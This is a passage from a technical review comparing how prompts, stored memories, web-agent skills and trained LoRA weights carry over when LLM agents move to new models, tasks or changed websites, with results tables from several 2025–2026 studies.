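Trained weights have no such shortcut. A LoRA adapter is a set of corrections to one model's own weights, so it won't fit a model with layers of a different size. If a new version keeps the same layout, the adapter may load, but the weights it was meant to correct have changed. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* that training also requires access to a model's parameters, while prompts work on models available only through an API. A developer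 who moves from an open model to a closed one therefore usually has to leave the trained weights behind.

The environment, practice tasks and scoring program can still be used to train the next model, although the training itself has to start again. The old agent can also pass on its behaviour through its trajectories, as the small planning model did in the experiments by Qian and colleagues.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how well the new model performs without it. Replacing the trained 7-billion-parameter model in *AgentGym-RL* with the frozen o3 would not have lowered the average score, but it would have lowered the ScienceWorld score by 15.5 points.

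A prompt can also go out of date when developers train the same model further, as Tiwari and colleagues found with a prompt generated with GEPA before RL.

### Moving memories to other tasks

Two early systems gave frozen agents a reusable memory. ExpeL (2023) stored general lessons from past attempts, and Agent Workflow Memory (2024) stored sequences of steps that had worked. Researchers have since tested how well such memories work on other kinds of task.

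Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, ran GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks, ranging from programming contests to fixing bugs in large projects. For each task, the agent received the three best-matching memories from the other benchmarks. The researchers stored the same earlier attempts in four forms, and the table gives the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries.

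| Form of memory | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3 |
| Trajectory: commands and their output | 53.4 |
| Workflow: the useful steps and their goal | 53.8 |
| Summary: what happened and why | 54.6 |
| Insight: a general lesson without file names | 56.0 |

More general memories helped more, but the differences were small. Out of roughly 490 tasks, agents solved about 18 more with the best form of memory than with no memory, and about five more with trajectories. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, trajectories lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 27.0%.

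Most of the useful lessons were about how to work. In one case, a lesson from programming contests, to check small fixes with a quick test, helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a large web framework. GPT-5 classified the reasons for newly solved tasks and attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to knowledge of algorithms. Memories also led to mistakes. The agent sometimes copied commands that didn't suit the new task, or relied on checks that didn't cover what the task required.

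These lessons also carried over between models. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of tasks in one attempt without memory, 52.8% with memories from Qwen3-Coder and 54.3% with its own.

The six coding benchmarks have a lot in common, including the command line and often the programming language. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. Seven memory systems, all using the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gained experience on household tasks in ALFWorld and were then tested on laboratory tasks in ScienceWorld. In a second test, the systems moved from answering HotpotQA's questions to checking claims against Wikipedia in FEVER. Every test task started from the same stored memory, so the agent couldn't learn from earlier test tasks.

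| Memory system | ScienceWorld, average progress (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 59.3 |
| Hippocam | 78.9 | 61.8 |
| ACE | 62.7 | 57.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3 | 55.8 |
| mem0 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| HiAgent | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| A-Mem | 42.1 | 55.8 |
| Letta | 40.8 | 59.9 |

In ScienceWorld, household experience helped four systems and hurt three. Hippocam, which Zeng and colleagues designed, gained 30 points. It repeatedly condenses old experience into facts and lessons but keeps the original records, which the agent can look up. It also makes extra model calls, so part of its lead could come from the additional computation. In a separate test where the agent kept learning in ScienceWorld, Hippocam scored 55.9% starting with an empty memory and 75.1% starting with household experience, which suggests that the experience itself mattered.

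In the same test, starting with memories from household tasks cut mem0's score on science tasks from 50.7% to 22.6%, and three other systems also did worse than with an empty memory. All these results come from single runs. Starting with memories from answering Wikipedia questions moved no system's score on FEVER, a claim-checking task, more than 3.5 points from the baseline, although those two tasks look more alike than household and science tasks do.

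*From Memory to Skills* (2026) found steadier gains of 2.6 to 5.1 points in six transfers between domains. Its agents kept learning in the new domain, so the transferred experience was only their starting point.

### Skills that stop working when a website changes

Web agents can store skills as small programs or written procedures, such as the steps for creating a project. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well these skills work when a site gets a new version or theme but the tasks stay the same. It has 355 tasks across GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. The table shows success rates in percent.

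| Method | Original site | Changed site | Changed site with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1 | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 41.8 | 15.8 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 41.2 | 19.1 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 17.8 | 9.7 |

The main comparison doesn't include an agent without skills, so the changed sites may simply be harder to use. Broken skills also can't fully explain the result, because the ASI agent called a stored skill in fewer than one in five tasks on the original site and at most one in ten on the changed one. The frozen model did most tasks without stored skills, working one page at a time.

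*EconSkills* (2026) includes the missing control by testing agents with and without a skill learned from a similar task. The agents looked up economic data on live websites. Across 100 pairs of tasks, the skill raised the success rate in 27, lowered it in 12 and made no difference in 61. Skills tended to help when a site had a stable page for the data. Sometimes a nearly relevant skill kept an agent on the wrong page after the agent had stopped making progress.

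Agents can also repair their skills. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), which introduced ASI, moved skills from WebArena's copies of websites to the real sites. Some skills no longer worked, for example because a button now opened a sidebar, but the agents often noticed and avoided using them. Letting the agents update their skills on the new site improved performance. Skills that carry over may mainly save steps. In *Beyond Domains* (2026), reusing skills across websites cut the number of actions by 8–10% compared with earlier methods, with the same success rate.

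### Is a prompt any less task-specific than a trained model?

An optimised prompt can be just as specialised as trained weights. GEPA's page of advice on writing a second Wikipedia query would be useless in WebShop. Lesort and colleagues found no clear improvement in play when they used their chess puzzle prompts in ordinary games. Flash Lite's moves were on average 52.7 hundredths of a pawn worse than the best available move, down from 56.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

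Optimising a harness can also narrow what an agent can do, as RL sometimes does. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a harness optimised for GPT-OSS-20B on three new sets of text-classification tasks. It did slightly better than the basic harness on two of them with one attempt, but 6 to 11 points worse on all three with 64 attempts. Part of the harness chose a prompt based on the number and average length of the category names, which is unlikely to suit every new task.

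The average gains from stored experience are also close to those from RL. Kim and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 points on unfamiliar coding benchmarks, about the same as the RL agents trained by Xi and colleagues gained in new environments. Both approaches can substantially lower scores when an agent moves from ALFWorld to ScienceWorld, where a Llama model lost 8 points after RL in the Meta study and Letta lost 8 points with stored memories. The models and measures are too different to say which approach transfers better. A fair test would adapt one model to an environment both ways, then test both versions in the same new environment.

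When a transfer succeeds, most of the performance comes from the frozen model. GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of the coding tasks without the memories and 56.0% with them. The best memories also rely on the model's ability, because advice to write a quick test is useful only to a model that can write one. A strong frozen model can therefore do well in a new environment even if its prompt contributes very little.

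Prompts are easier to undo. If old advice in a prompt hurts performance in a new environment, the developer can delete it and get the original model back. The developer can also detach a LoRA adapter, but Park and colleagues note that a system serving many tasks then has to load the right adapter for each request. Switching prompts or adapters works only if somebody knows which environment the agent is in and has already prepared one for it.
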